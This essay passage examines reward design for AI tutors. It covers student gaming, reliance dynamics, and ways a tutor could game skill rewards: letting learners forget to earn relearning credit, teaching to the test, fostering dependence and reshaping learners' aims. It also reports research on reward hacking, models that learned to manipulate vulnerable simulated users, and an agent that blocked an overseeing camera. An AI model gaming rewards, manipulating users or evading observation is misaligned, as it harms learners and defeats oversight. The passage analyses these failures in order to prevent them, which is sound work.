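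Outside help, from a friend or another chatbot, is harder to deal with because the tutor can't observe it. It can corrupt almost any reward, including one based on a delayed take-home test. If 30% of learners can solve a hard problem alone, and 60% of the others paste it into another chatbot and get it right, the tutor records a success rate of 72%. If 65% can solve a moderate problem alone, and only 10% of the rest get the answer elsewhere, the tutor records 68.5%. It will wrongly rate the hard problem as better suited to these learners, because the recorded success rate includes the other chatbot's answers.

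Learners can also do badly on purpose. If wrong answers lead to easier problems, a few early mistakes make the rest of the lesson more comfortable. The tutor then observes errors, followed by easy problems and a run of correct answers from a contented learner, so it learns to lower the difficulty sooner. There is little evidence that people do this. In the timed-chatbot study described earlier, one student admitted being tempted to answer wrongly to unlock the chatbot sooner.

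Learners who deliberately score low on a pre-test inflate their measured gain. Someone who could get 12 of 20 questions right but gets 6 on purpose, and later gets 14, shows a raw gain of 0.40 instead of 0.10. Learners have a reason to do this if improvement counts towards a grade, or if low scorers get a shorter course. If they do it equally under every policy, it adds noise to the reward without favouring any policy. But if a policy encourages it by giving low scorers a short, easy course, more learners may deliberately score low as they hear about it, and each one will make that course look more effective.

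### Gaming in a classroom tutor

The 2004 study measured how strongly gaming is associated with poor learning. Seventy students aged about 12 to 14, in five classrooms, spent two class periods with a Cognitive Tutor that taught how to draw and interpret scatterplots. Two of the researchers watched the students in a fixed order, using peripheral vision for 20 seconds at a time, and recorded what each student was doing. They made 563 observations, about eight per student.

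The observers saw 24% of the students game the system at least once. Gaming took up only 3% of the students' time, compared with 11% for off-topic chat. Yet the frequency of gaming correlated at −0.38 with post-test scores, about as strongly as pre-test scores (0.32) or general achievement in the course (0.36) did. The correlation for off-topic chat was −0.19 and not statistically significant.

Students who gamed often also knew less to begin with, so Baker and colleagues compared them with students who had started equally low.

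| Students | Number | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamed often | 8 | 8% | 44% |
| Never seen gaming, low pre-test | 24 | 7% | 68% |
| All those never seen gaming | 53 | 49% | 78% |

The gap of 24 points between the first two rows is large, but with eight students it is only marginally significant (p = 0.10). The groups are also rough, because each student had only about eight short observations and a single sighting of gaming could be enough to put someone in the "often" group. A stronger result is that, among all students with complete data, gaming had a correlation of −0.34 with the final score after the researchers adjusted for the pre-test and general achievement. This is an association, and the test came at the end of the lesson, so the study can't show how much gaming reduced lasting skill.

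Lost time alone is unlikely to explain the link between gaming and scores, because off-topic chat took up more of the lesson than gaming did but was less closely tied to scores. Baker and colleagues suggest that students may game on exactly the steps they find hardest, where practice would help most. Alternatively, gaming may be a sign that a student is trying to perform well in the software rather than learn from it. They doubt that boredom explains gaming, since students who often gamed spent about as much time on other distractions as everyone else.

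Later research found no single cause of gaming. Baker, Walonoski and colleagues (2008), in *Why Students Engage in “Gaming the System” Behavior in Interactive Learning Environments*, report that in the systems researchers have studied, between 10% and 40% of students game at least some of the time. They list 13 possible reasons, including a wish for more control, a dislike of mathematics and a belief that ability is innate, and note that students tend to game on steps they find difficult. Baker's retrospective describes a study that compared lessons on 79 features and found that a cluster of them predicted a considerable part of the variation in gaming. So gaming depends partly on the software, and a tutor that chooses activities can make it more or less common without anyone intending that.

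Baker also tells of a colleague who questioned whether gaming was worth studying, because students in her laboratory stopped when she asked them to. In classrooms, students typically start again as soon as the teacher walks away. Students in a school may therefore still game a tutor often, even if it passed a trial with paid volunteers.

### Asking a chatbot for answers

A chatbot makes the shortcut easier, since a learner can ask for the answer in plain words. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (Kobler, Clemson and colleagues, 2026) analysed 500 conversations from four university courses, 400 with tools designed to guide students and 100 with an unrestricted assistant. A language model classified 66.5% of the guided conversations and 92% of the unrestricted ones as mainly answer-seeking. The unrestricted assistant still scored slightly higher on a measure of conversational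 engagement, so rewarding a tutor for engagement would not have favoured guiding students.

Student satisfaction would have been no better as a reward. In a separate set of 100 conversations about English writing, students' ratings of the chatbot were almost uncorrelated (−0.02) with whether they were exploring ideas or seeking answers.

The 66.5% probably overstates the problem. One of the guided tools was for practising past exam questions, and its conversations scored lowest of all for learning orientation, although testing oneself is a good way to learn. The language model also flagged 72% of that tool's conversations as about assignments, while human raters flagged 7%. A tutor that lost reward for every flagged conversation would learn to avoid setting practice questions.

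*Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (Tompkins, Wasinger et al., 2026) gives a more favourable picture. It examined 142,526 messages that 309 students in a cybersecurity course sent to a tutor over a semester. Only 3.5% of the messages directly requested a solution, even though the exercises made up 80% of the grade. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the previous study, which judged the general aim of whole conversations rather than counting explicit requests in single messages. The tutor also had no access to the solutions, so students had less to gain from asking. Some students repeatedly submitted code and error messages instead, which can be honest debugging or a way to have the tutor do the work piece by piece.

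Learners' aims can also change during a session. In *Changes in Help-Seeking Strategies Predict unaided Performance during AI-based Mathematical Learning*, Abdelghani, Kaiser and Murayama (2026) gave 112 German ninth-graders a chatbot and asked them to prepare for a later test. The students had no assignment to finish, so they had little to gain from collecting answers, but their requests still shifted from explanations towards answers and confirmation during the session. A 2025 review, *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning*, describes a similar drift across sessions, with students engaging critically at first and gradually coming to rely on direct answers.

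Before starting, the ninth-graders chose goals such as understanding concepts or finishing as soon as possible. The help they then requested matched these goals 32.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% expected by chance. Students whose requests shifted towards understanding tended to score higher on a test without the chatbot, though the overall mix of requests did not predict scores. This is only an association, and each student's shift was measured from little data, since the average student sent about eight messages.

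Rewarding the tutor for that change would be a mistake, because the tutor could increase it by discouraging good questions at the start, much as a learner can increase a measured gain by failing the pre-test.

### How reliance can grow without cheating

None of this requires bad faith. In the model of reliance mentioned earlier, Huang and Vishnoi follow two quantities between 0 and 1. Skill, θ, determines how well the person works alone, and delegation, p, is the share of tasks that the person hands to the AI. They change over time at these rates:

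rate of change of θ = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

rate of change of p = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

The first equation describes practice and forgetting. Skill grows through the tasks the person does alone, and grows more when there is more left to learn. It decays through the tasks the person delegates, at a rate set by Δ. In the second equation, θₐ is the AI's skill, and the squared terms are the expected errors of the person and the AI. Delegation rises when the AI makes the smaller error and falls when the person does, at a rate set by κ. The factors θ(1 − θ) and p(1 − p) keep θ and p between 0 and 1.

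The model has two stable outcomes. The person either has full skill and delegates nothing (θ = 1, p = 0) or has no skill and delegates everything (θ = 0, p = 1). A *saddle* lies between these outcomes. Skill and delegation stay constant at that point, but almost any small disturbance leads to one outcome or the other. With Huang and Vishnoi's default values (θₐ = 0.5, κ = 3 and Δ = 2), the saddle is at a skill of 0.5 and a delegation of 1/3. There the person and the AI are equally good, and the gain from practice (2/3 × 1/2) equals the loss from delegation (2 × 1/3 × 1/2).

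Now take someone who starts with a skill of 0.4 and delegates 30% of tasks:

rate for θ = 0.4 × 0.6 × (0.7 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.24 × 0.18 = 0.0432

rate for p = 3 × 0.3 × 0.7 × (0.36 − 0.25) = 0.63 × 0.11 = 0.0693

After a step of 0.1 time units, skill is about 0.404 and delegation about 0.307. Skill is rising, and the average error across all tasks is 0.327, compared with 0.36 for the person alone. But delegation is rising faster than skill, and it reduces the practice that skill depends on. If we calculate further steps in the same way, skill peaks at about 0.43, when the person delegates about 40% of tasks, and then declines towards zero.

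Without the AI, the person's skill would have initially grown at 0.144, more than three times as fast. After roughly a quarter of a time unit, they would have overtaken the average performance of the same person using the AI, long before the assisted person's skill stopped rising. Someone who tracks only their own progress would therefore see no warning until well after the AI had stopped being an advantage.

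Small differences at the start can decide the outcome. A person with the same skill who begins by delegating 20% of tasks passes the AI's skill level, loses the incentive to delegate and ends with full skill. If delegation stayed fixed at 30%, skill would settle at about 0.54, higher than where it began, so the lasting loss comes from the way delegation responds to results. A more capable AI makes the loss more likely. If the AI's skill is 0.7, the saddle point moves to a skill of 0.7 and a delegation of about 0.18, so many more starting points lead to the low-skill outcome.

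A tutor rewarded for the quality of finished work would make this worse. Delegating to the tutor improves the work, which raises the tutor's reward and gives the learner a reason to delegate. This can happen even if neither aims to avoid learning.

Huang and Vishnoi did not calibrate the model to people. They intend it to describe general patterns, not the size or speed of any real effect. The total loss of skill follows from their assumption that unused skill decays to zero. When they let people learn something from the AI's work, the bad outcome still exists, but people keep some skill. Nobody knows whether most real learners have a tipping point, or where it would be.

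### Whose goal should the reward serve?

A learner who asks for an answer may simply want the answer, so what looks like gaming may not be a fault in the measurement. A designer who trains a tutor to withhold the answer is deciding for the learner which of their goals matters more.

One argument for withholding solutions is that learners often share the designer's priorities when they stop to think. In *Skepticism vs. Convenience* (2026), a survey of physics students, a slight majority reported using language models to get solutions more often than they believed was best for learning. Most also thought they would learn more by using the models more often to create practice problems. A tutor that declines to give the solution may therefore serve what these students want on reflection better than one that gives it whenever they ask. Learners also misjudge which methods work, as the students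 who practised keystrokes in blocks did, so the method they ask for is weaker evidence of their interests than the goal they choose.

That survey doesn't show that students regret asking for solutions more often than they think is best for learning. They may have another exam tomorrow, or a job, and have decided that this assignment isn't worth two hours.

A tutor that overrides a learner's choices for the learner's own good is open to the objection that it is paternalistic. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that an adult's own good is not a sufficient reason to force them to act differently, partly because people usually know their own circumstances better than anyone else. A tutor knows very little about those circumstances. The same request for an answer can come from a student who is avoiding work, one who is checking a finished solution, or one who has been stuck for an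 hour.

Students can also learn to manage their own use of language models. In *Characterizing Students' LLM Usage Behaviors and Their Association with Learning* (2026), students who had used the models on their assignments did significantly worse on the first midterm than those who hadn't. As the course went on, most appeared to adjust their use so that it helped their learning, without explicit guidance. A tutor that withheld answers from the start might have prevented the low midterm scores, but it might also have kept students from learning to make that adjustment. The group was small, and the course's assignments were closely connected to its exams. People have less chance to correct themselves when the consequences arrive years later.

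Withholding help can also hurt people who would have used it well. Baker and colleagues made this point in 2004, when designers were already removing the final hint or delaying it for everyone because a minority misused it. Many students with little prior knowledge make good use of help, and those who want to game the system may find another way. Students who use chatbots can switch to a different one. The instructors in *Relying on LLMs* (2026), a study of computer science education, wanted default restrictions, along with game-like or empathetic elements to keep students from switching to models that just give answers.

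The charge of paternalism is also weaker when learners can easily leave. A tutor that openly declines to solve a problem restricts the learner very little if another program will solve it in seconds. The charge is much stronger if the school blocks the alternatives, or if the tutor pretends not to know the answer. Sometimes a restriction also protects other people, which Mill's principle allows. Patients rely on a nursing certificate as evidence that its holder can calculate a dose, so an examiner who insists on unassisted work is protecting them.

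### Consent, choice and age

A designer can ask learners in advance when the tutor should withhold answers, rather than have it always answer or always withhold. In the 1972 essay *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin discussed Odysseus, who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore any later order to release him. The crew followed his considered wish over a passing one. A learner could similarly tell a tutor on Sunday not to give full solutions before Friday's test. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, even a modest commitment of this kind can be enough. If the person in the example subtracted an extra 0.11 from the value of delegating each task to account for lost practice, delegation would stop rising at once and skill would grow to its maximum.

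Advance consent has its own difficulties. The ninth-graders' stated goals barely predicted the help they later requested. They may have drifted from what they really wanted, in which case holding them to their stated goals would help, or they may have learned more about the task and sensibly changed their minds. A commitment should therefore be specific, expire soon and include a way out that takes a little effort, such as a ten-minute wait.

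Another approach is to let the learner choose openly between a task mode and a learning mode. In task mode, the tutor gives the answer and earns reward for a correct, useful result. In learning mode, it earns reward for the learner's later unassisted performance. This lets people who only want the answer get it, and it keeps their sessions from distorting the measure of learning. But if the average session earns 0.9 in task mode and 0.3 in learning mode, a tutor trained on both will gain by making learning mode tedious enough that people switch. The designer can avoid this by training a separate tutor for each mode, so that neither gains when a learner moves to the other.

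Some designs let someone other than the learner decide when the tutor may give a full worked answer. *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors* (Kadir, 2026) describes a tutor in which only an instructor, a platform policy or an accessibility plan can authorise one. This is reasonable for a graded exercise, and the accessibility plan matters because some students need a different kind of help. But the strictest version replaced 581 of 599 draft replies with standard ones, and automated judges rated the results as less helpful. Kadir's experiments don't test whether withholding answers improves learning, so they can't show that the loss of helpfulness is justified.

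For children, the case for withholding is stronger. Mill excluded them from his principle. Dworkin described a parent's restrictions as a wager that the child will later see their wisdom. Joel Feinberg argued in *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980) that adults hold some of a child's rights in trust and should not let choices close off options that the child will want as an adult. An adult who has an AI do the fractions in a recipe loses very little, but a ten-year-old who never learns fractions loses access to most later mathematics without being able to understand that loss.

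A sensible default for children is therefore to require a real attempt before showing a solution, with a teacher able to change the setting. For adults, the tutor should by default ask which mode they want and accept the answer. It could give teenagers more control as they get older. Even young children can have some choice, such as which problem to do next. Baker and colleagues' 2008 paper cites research in which control over fairly minor parts of a lesson improved motivation and sometimes learning, and suggests that this may be partly because students with some control have less reason to game the system.

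## How a tutor could game a reward for skill itself

Suppose a tutor's reward depends only on unassisted tests that measure skill accurately and that neither the learner nor the tutor can tamper with. The tutor could still earn a high reward by teaching badly, because the designer must also decide which changes in skill count, whose skill counts and when to stop counting. Some of the failures below have occurred in tutors, and some in schools that officials judged by test scores. Others follow from the reward, but nobody has reported them so far.

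### Forgetting and relearning

Suppose the tutor receives a reward equal to each rise in a learner's skill and no penalty when skill falls. Raising skill from 0.5 to 0.7 gives a reward of 0.2. If the tutor then stops reviewing the material, skill falls back to 0.5, and teaching the same thing again gives another 0.2.

| What the tutor does | Final skill | Reward for gains only | Reward for gains minus losses |
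|---|---|---|---|
| Raises skill to 0.7 and keeps it there | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Raises skill to 0.9 and keeps it there | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Raises skill to 0.7 and lets it fall to 0.5, ten times | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0 |

Few designers would choose this reward on purpose, but a test schedule can create it by accident. If learners take a test every Monday and Friday, and the reward adds up the improvements from Monday to Friday, then forgetting over the weekend doesn't reduce the tutor's reward. If a learner scores 0.5 every Monday and 0.7 every Friday, the tutor receives a reward of 0.2 every week, all year.

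For tutors, this failure has only been derived in theory. The reward in Bassen's linear algebra tutor did not count losses in skill, but it was given only once per learner, so the tutor could not collect it repeatedly. The closest evidence is from Zhai's simulated vocabulary course, where a tutor rewarded only for restoring recall rushed through new words and then had to reteach the forgotten ones.

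The same mistake has caused trouble elsewhere in reinforcement learning. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes a 1998 report by Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, who trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point.

### Potential-based shaping

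There is a standard way to reward progress without creating such loops. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, start from a true reward R, such as the score on a delayed test, and add a bonus at every step:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s and s′ are the current and next states, and the *potential* Φ is any number the designer assigns to each state, such as the learner's estimated skill. Ng and colleagues proved that this bonus never changes which policy is best, and that no other bonus based on moves between states is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged unless the designer knows more about the problem.

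With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a rise from 0.5 to 0.7 gives a reward of 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.13, and the fall back to 0.5 gives 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.25. Discounted to the start, the round trip totals 0.13 − 0.9 × 0.25 = −0.095. Leaving the learner at 0.5 for the same two steps also totals −0.095, so the tutor gains nothing from the round trip.

The intermediate terms cancel, as they did for Learning to Coach, so a course of n steps leaves only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). The tutor can't affect Φ(s₀), but it can affect the final state, sₙ. The guarantee can therefore fail when training stops after a finite number of steps, as *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains. The usual remedy is to set the potential to zero at the end of the course, whatever the learner knows by then.

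This condition matters a lot if the potential comes from a learner model. Suppose two tutors start with an estimate of 0.5, there is no discounting, and the true reward is the score on a later test.

| Teaching | Final estimate | Later test | Total if the final potential stays | Total if it is zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that are easy to guess | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary questions | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

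Under this condition, the bonus gives the tutor credit for the test score early and subtracts it at the end. An error in the learner model then can't change which policy is best, whereas with a direct reward for estimated knowledge, the same error makes the goal itself wrong. Wiewiora (2011) proved that adding the bonus has the same effect on learning as using the potential as the program's first estimate of each state's value. A poor potential may therefore slow training, but the program can correct for it with experience. The method also extends to hidden states such as skill, according to *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024).

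Shaping preserves the best policy for R even when R is a bad reward. If R rewards gains and ignores losses, a tutor with a shaping bonus will still let learners forget. If the designer drops the delayed test and keeps only the bonus, every policy gets the same total reward. Shaping can therefore speed up training when a test supplies the reward, but it can't replace the test.

### Lower starting scores

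Subtracting a pre-test score is harmless when learners take the pre-test before the tutor's first decision. In a course with several units, each with its own pre-test, the tutor can influence the scores on every pre-test after the first.

A reward for the skill gained in each unit can penalise transfer. For example, a child might start a unit on comparing fractions at 0.5 if the tutor explained common denominators thoroughly in the previous unit, on adding fractions, but at 0.3 if the tutor taught addition as a bare procedure. If the child finishes at 0.8 either way, the thorough explanation lowers the tutor's reward for the second unit by 0.2.

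This too has only been derived in theory for tutors, but there is evidence of it in schools. North Carolina set schools' targets using their pupils' earlier scores, so a good result in one year raised the next year's target. In *The Dynamic Effects of Educational Accountability* (2016), Hugh Macartney showed that schools had more reason to hold back the longer they would keep the same pupils, and found evidence that they did, mainly by reducing effort.

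### Missing learners

As an earlier example showed, a tutor can raise its average score by driving away weak learners. Training can produce such a tutor without any plan to exclude people. If the program discards every lesson that has no final score, it never learns from the lessons in which a harsh opening problem made someone leave. In the remaining lessons, harsh openings go with high scores, so the program uses them more.

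Selective dropout has distorted comparisons between tutors, possibly including Bassen's, but nobody has reported a tutor that learned to cause it. Schools have done something similar. In *Testing, Crime and Punishment* (2006), David Figlio examined more than 41,000 incidents in Florida in which schools suspended two students. Lower-scoring students got longer suspensions all year, but the gap grew around the time of the state test, and only in the grades that took it. Brian Jacob's *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (2005) found that Chicago schools placed more students in special education after the city attached consequences to test scores.

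A tutor rewarded for getting learners past a threshold can neglect weak learners while keeping them enrolled. Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach's *Left Behind by Design* (2010) examined the scores of Chicago fifth-graders after officials began judging schools largely by how many pupils reached a set standard. Scores rose for pupils in the middle, who were close enough to the standard that extra teaching could help them reach it, but the weakest pupils' scores did not rise. A tutor rewarded for each skill that passes 95% has the same incentive, as the choice between adding and comparing fractions showed.

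### Teaching only what the test covers

Suppose a course has ten topics and fifty lessons, and each lesson raises the student's score on its topic by 10 points, up to 100. Five lessons on each topic give a score of 50 on every topic. If the test covers only five topics and the tutor gives all its lessons to those, the test score doubles to 100 while the average over the whole course stays at 50. If later lessons on a topic add less than early ones, the average is lower than it would be with the lessons spread evenly.

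Tutors have already gamed rewards for skill, though only with simulated students. In the extreme case, the tutor leaks answers. In a milder case, Macina's largest tutor stopped asking students to work alone because the benefits of doing so came too late to count on its test.

The evidence from schools is strong. In Jacob's study, mathematics and reading scores rose sharply on the test that carried consequences, but younger pupils did no better on a separate state exam that carried none. Teachers also shifted time away from science and social studies. In 1991, Daniel Koretz and colleagues reported a similar pattern in a school district that had replaced its test. Average third-grade mathematics scores dropped by about half a school year, then recovered over the next few years. When the researchers gave pupils the old test again, scores on it had fallen by about as much as scores on the new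 one had risen, so the gains were specific to whichever test teachers were preparing pupils for.

Some of that preparation was surely useful, since the topics on a test are usually worth knowing. The damage depends on how much the test leaves out and how precisely the teacher can predict its contents. A tutor with the results of thousands of learners on the same test can predict the contents very well, even if nobody shows it the questions.

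### Making the learner need the tutor

A reward for unassisted skill can still encourage a tutor to keep learners dependent. Suppose the tutor earns a learner's score on a weekly unassisted quiz for as long as the learner stays enrolled. A learner who quickly reaches 0.8 and leaves after ten weeks earns the tutor at most 8 points, while one held at 0.6 for forty weeks earns it 24. The tutor gains by keeping people from finishing, and the designer can remove this incentive only by continuing to count learners' skill after they leave.

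The tutor can also make learners depend on it in ways that a skill test doesn't measure. If it always decides what to review and when, a learner may pass every unassisted quiz and still be unable to plan a week's study.

The chatbot experiments showed that people come to rely on AI help, but no one has shown a tutor learning to cause reliance because its reward favoured doing so. Teachers have faced a similar incentive. In *Incentives to Teach Badly* (2014), Seema Jayachandran studied schools in Nepal that sold extra tutoring to their own pupils. The evidence suggests that their teachers covered less during the school day, which most hurt the pupils who didn't buy the extra lessons.

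### Is any imperfect test safe?

A designer could patch these failures one at a time, or look for a test so good that training on it can never do harm. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when such a proxy exists. They call a true reward and a proxy *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_true(π) < J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′)

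where J is the total reward that a policy can expect. In other words, there is at least one pair of policies that the proxy ranks the wrong way round. Their main result is that, among all possible policies, including those that choose actions partly at random, only two kinds of proxy escape. One ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. The other is useless because it gives every policy the same score. (A true reward that is the same for every policy can't be hacked either, but then nothing is at stake.)

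The result is surprising because a proxy can easily rank a short list of policies correctly. Here are three invented teaching methods and a tutor that mixes two of them:

| Method | Score a month later (true) | Score at the end (proxy) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 |
| B | 60 | 55 |
| C | 70 | 80 |
| C for 30% of learners, A for the rest | 56 | 59 |

The proxy ranks A, B and C correctly but scores the mixture above B, although the mixture is worse a month later. B is exactly halfway between the other two on the true measure, so its proxy score must also be halfway, at 65, to avoid every such reversal. With enough policies available, avoiding reversals requires the proxy to match the true reward everywhere, apart from its scale and starting point.

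Restricting the tutor to a finite list of policies can help, but restricting attention to policies that score close to the maximum doesn't. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any such list, provided the policies really differ, there is a useful, unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward. A designer who offers a tutor six fixed lesson plans can also check whether the test ranks them correctly, but there is no such list for a tutor that can write anything.

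A tutor trained on a test will not necessarily harm its learners. In the table, a tutor that maximises the proxy will choose C, which is also best a month later. The definition counts any reversal, however small or unlikely to be reached in training, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that it may be too strict. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls it clearly too restrictive and proposes another, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states as a formula. Under this second definition, the proxy must correlate with the true reward under some existing policy, and hacking occurs if the policy that maximises the proxy has a lower true reward than the existing one. This standard is more useful for education because a school wants to know whether a tutor leaves pupils worse off than the teaching it replaces.

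Harmful reversals do occur in training. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a language model held conversations with simulated users while another model scored its replies. The scores kept rising throughout training, but results on a separate evaluation improved at first and then declined. Among other habits, the language model learned to put several questions in one message. It wasn't a tutor, but it was trained much like the tutors that teach by conversation.

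### Changing what the learner wants

All the failures described so far leave learners with less skill than they could have had. A tutor can also raise skill by changing the learner's motives and aims in ways the learner would object to.

Suppose a tutor is rewarded for the mathematical skill of a child who plays in the school orchestra and finds mathematics dull. The tutor could spend four weeks of lessons persuading the child that music is a waste of time, giving up 2 points of skill a week. Afterwards, the child has more time for mathematics and gains an extra half point each week, which makes up for the loss after another sixteen weeks. A tutor that plans a month ahead has no reason to try this, but over a forty-week school year the persuasion produces a net gain of 10 points.

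Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this problem in general in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They extend the Markov decision process so that the state includes everything that affects how a person judges what happens, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the AI's actions can change these. In one example, a system can expose a man named Bob to conspiracy theories. He values the first exposure at −100, but it makes him a believer, and he values each later one at +100. If the system maximises Bob's total satisfaction over more than two steps, as he judges it at each moment, its best policy is to convert him.

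Their Theorem 1 covers a simple case in which a person has two possible sets of preferences, actions have certain effects, and a change from one set to the other can't be undone. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, every optimal policy will cause the change when the horizon is long enough.

Designers can't avoid this by forbidding influence, because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, influence may be the main purpose of an educational assistant. A good teacher often does get a child interested in mathematics. The designer therefore needs to say whose judgement of the change counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers, and five of them would lead to quite different tutors for the child in the orchestra:

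| Whose judgement counts | What the tutor may do |
|---|---|
| The child's at the start | Avoid mathematics, even if the child would come to enjoy it |
| The child's at each moment | Attack music, if later satisfaction outweighs the early distress |
| The child's at the end | Use any influence that leaves the child satisfied |
| The child's as it would have developed without a tutor | Ignore any interest the child wouldn't have found alone |
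| Every version of the child, each preferring the tutor to no tutor | Only what all of them welcome, which may be nothing |

A reward for long-term skill is a sixth answer, in which the designer picks one standard and applies it throughout. Carroll and colleagues don't object to this if the standard leads to good behaviour, but the AI still has an incentive to change the person. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI that serves this ambition persuades him to become one, and he hates the life. A tutor that maximises only skill at the piano could likewise persuade a child to take up a life of playing that the child hates.

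No one has reported a tutor that learned to reshape its learners' aims, so this failure has also only been inferred. But *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), by Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues, reports later simulations in which language models trained on users' approval learned to manipulate those users. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable, the models learned to pick them out and behaved properly with the others. An average over all learners could easily hide such behaviour in a tutor.

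A shorter horizon removes some of these incentives, because the tutor is no longer rewarded for persuasion that takes a long time to work. But it also leaves out harms that appear later. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which raises clicks today and destroys trust later, so only a system with a short horizon would be expected to choose it. A tutor with a short horizon could similarly give students the answer, which helps them with the current problem at the expense of their long-term skill.

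### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

*MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to shorten the horizon without making the system ignore the future. Training credits each action only with its immediate reward plus an *approval* score, which is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, so what actually happens afterwards doesn't affect the credit.

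MONA would remove the incentive for the forget-and-relearn cycle. In ordinary reinforcement learning, skipping a review can be credited with the 0.2 reward that the tutor later gets for reteaching the material. Under MONA, the reward for skipping a review depends only on a teacher's judgment of that choice. Likewise, the tutor would be rewarded for spending four weeks talking a child out of music only if a teacher approved of the plan.

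Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three artificial settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write trivial tests, so it scored well on its own tests and badly on hidden ones. It scored lower on its own tests and higher on the hidden ones when trained with MONA. A tutor that sets its learners' quizzes is in much the same position. In another setting, a simple simulated agent had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera, but with ordinary training it learned to block the camera and push in two boxes.

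MONA doesn't stop a tutor from fooling the overseer with a single action. If a teacher wrongly approves of a generous hint, the tutor will learn to give generous hints. Farquhar and colleagues also warn that approval must not depend on the observed results of the system's actions. When they based approval on what a fixed copy of the model went on to do, the reward hacking returned.

That restriction is a drawback for a tutor, which should pursue the slow benefits of teaching. Under MONA, those benefits can influence training only through the overseer's predictions, and the memory experiments showed that people often predict them badly. For example, an overseer who followed the accepted teaching principles of Atkinson's day would have trained away the best vocabulary policy because it caused errors during the lesson. Farquhar and colleagues accept this drawback in general, noting that a system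 trained this way would struggle to find a move like AlphaGo's move 37, which looked like a mistake to expert Go players but turned out to be brilliant.

An overseer could use published research on spacing, or a formula fitted to earlier learners' results a year later, instead of intuition, provided it scores each proposed action before seeing how the present learner responds. The designer could also let training count real results for a limited number of steps and use approval for everything beyond them. With a limit of one week, a tutor could discover that a review on Thursday helps on Friday, while a month-long campaign against music would earn nothing unless the overseer approved. But the tutor could not discover the benefits of spacing over months. In the box-pushing experiment, longer limits made hacking more likely, but the agent needed them to perform well when the approval was inaccurate.

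No one has tried MONA on a tutor, and later work suggests that good approval will be hard to get. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) returned to the box-pushing task and replaced perfect approval with approval from a trained model. The best version never blocked the camera, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with perfect approval. Heath's training runs were very short and mostly done once, so longer runs might improve performance or might lead to hacking again. The absence of hacking is also weak evidence of safety, because an agent that gets very little done has few chances to cheat.

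## Safeguards in training, testing and use

Every reward described so far can go wrong, so a designer also needs safeguards that still work when the reward is mistaken. Some act during training and others only once the tutor is teaching people, but none catches every problem.

### Limits instead of penalties

A hard limit removes a bad action, while a penalty only makes it less rewarding. If an algebra tutor picks its actions from a list, the program can leave "show the full solution" off the list until the pupil has made two attempts, so no reward can make the tutor show it earlier.

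Fixed rules on what the tutor may do stop only failures that the designer has foreseen and can describe precisely. If the tutor must withhold the solution until the pupil has made two attempts, the pupil can still type rubbish twice to unlock it. A tutor that writes its own hints can also write hints that amount to a solution.

The veto in ClinTutor-R1, the medical tutor described earlier, is a very large penalty, not a hard limit. But He and colleagues also had two programs review the tutor's messages in the simulator, one for medical accuracy and one for safety and ethics, and the tutor had to revise any message that either rejected. The reviewers can catch bad advice whatever the reward encourages, but they are language models too and may not recognise it.

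Research on learning can narrow the choices further. Beginners tend to learn more from worked examples, and more advanced learners from solving problems. A tutor that chooses freely between an example and a problem twenty times has 1,048,576 possible sequences. If it can switch at most once, from examples to problems, it has 21. Records of a few hundred pupils can provide some evidence about 21 sequences, and the designer can check whether the reward ranks them sensibly. The evidence for this approach is indirect. As described earlier, policies that chose between activities have a better record than policies that ordered topics, but as of 2018 researchers had not tried training a tutor only to time the switch. The drawback is that the tutor can't discover the benefits of sequences the theory rules out, such as returning to examples after a long break.

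### Checking replies before the learner sees them

Hard limits are difficult to apply to a tutor that writes freely, because a leak can take any wording. The release control that Kadir built puts a checkpoint between the tutor and the student:

1. The platform picks one of five levels of disclosure, from asking for the student's next step to giving a full worked answer.
2. A language model writes a reply.
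3. A fast checker looks for forbidden numbers, equations and operations.
4. In the stricter mode, another language model (the verifier) reads the conversation and the reference solution and looks for leaks that the checker missed.
5. If either one rejects the reply, or the verifier breaks down, the student gets a standard reply.

Students can't unlock the answer by claiming to have permission. In tests, the system refused 20 such claims and 20 permissions that belonged to a different problem, and accepted all 60 genuine requests.

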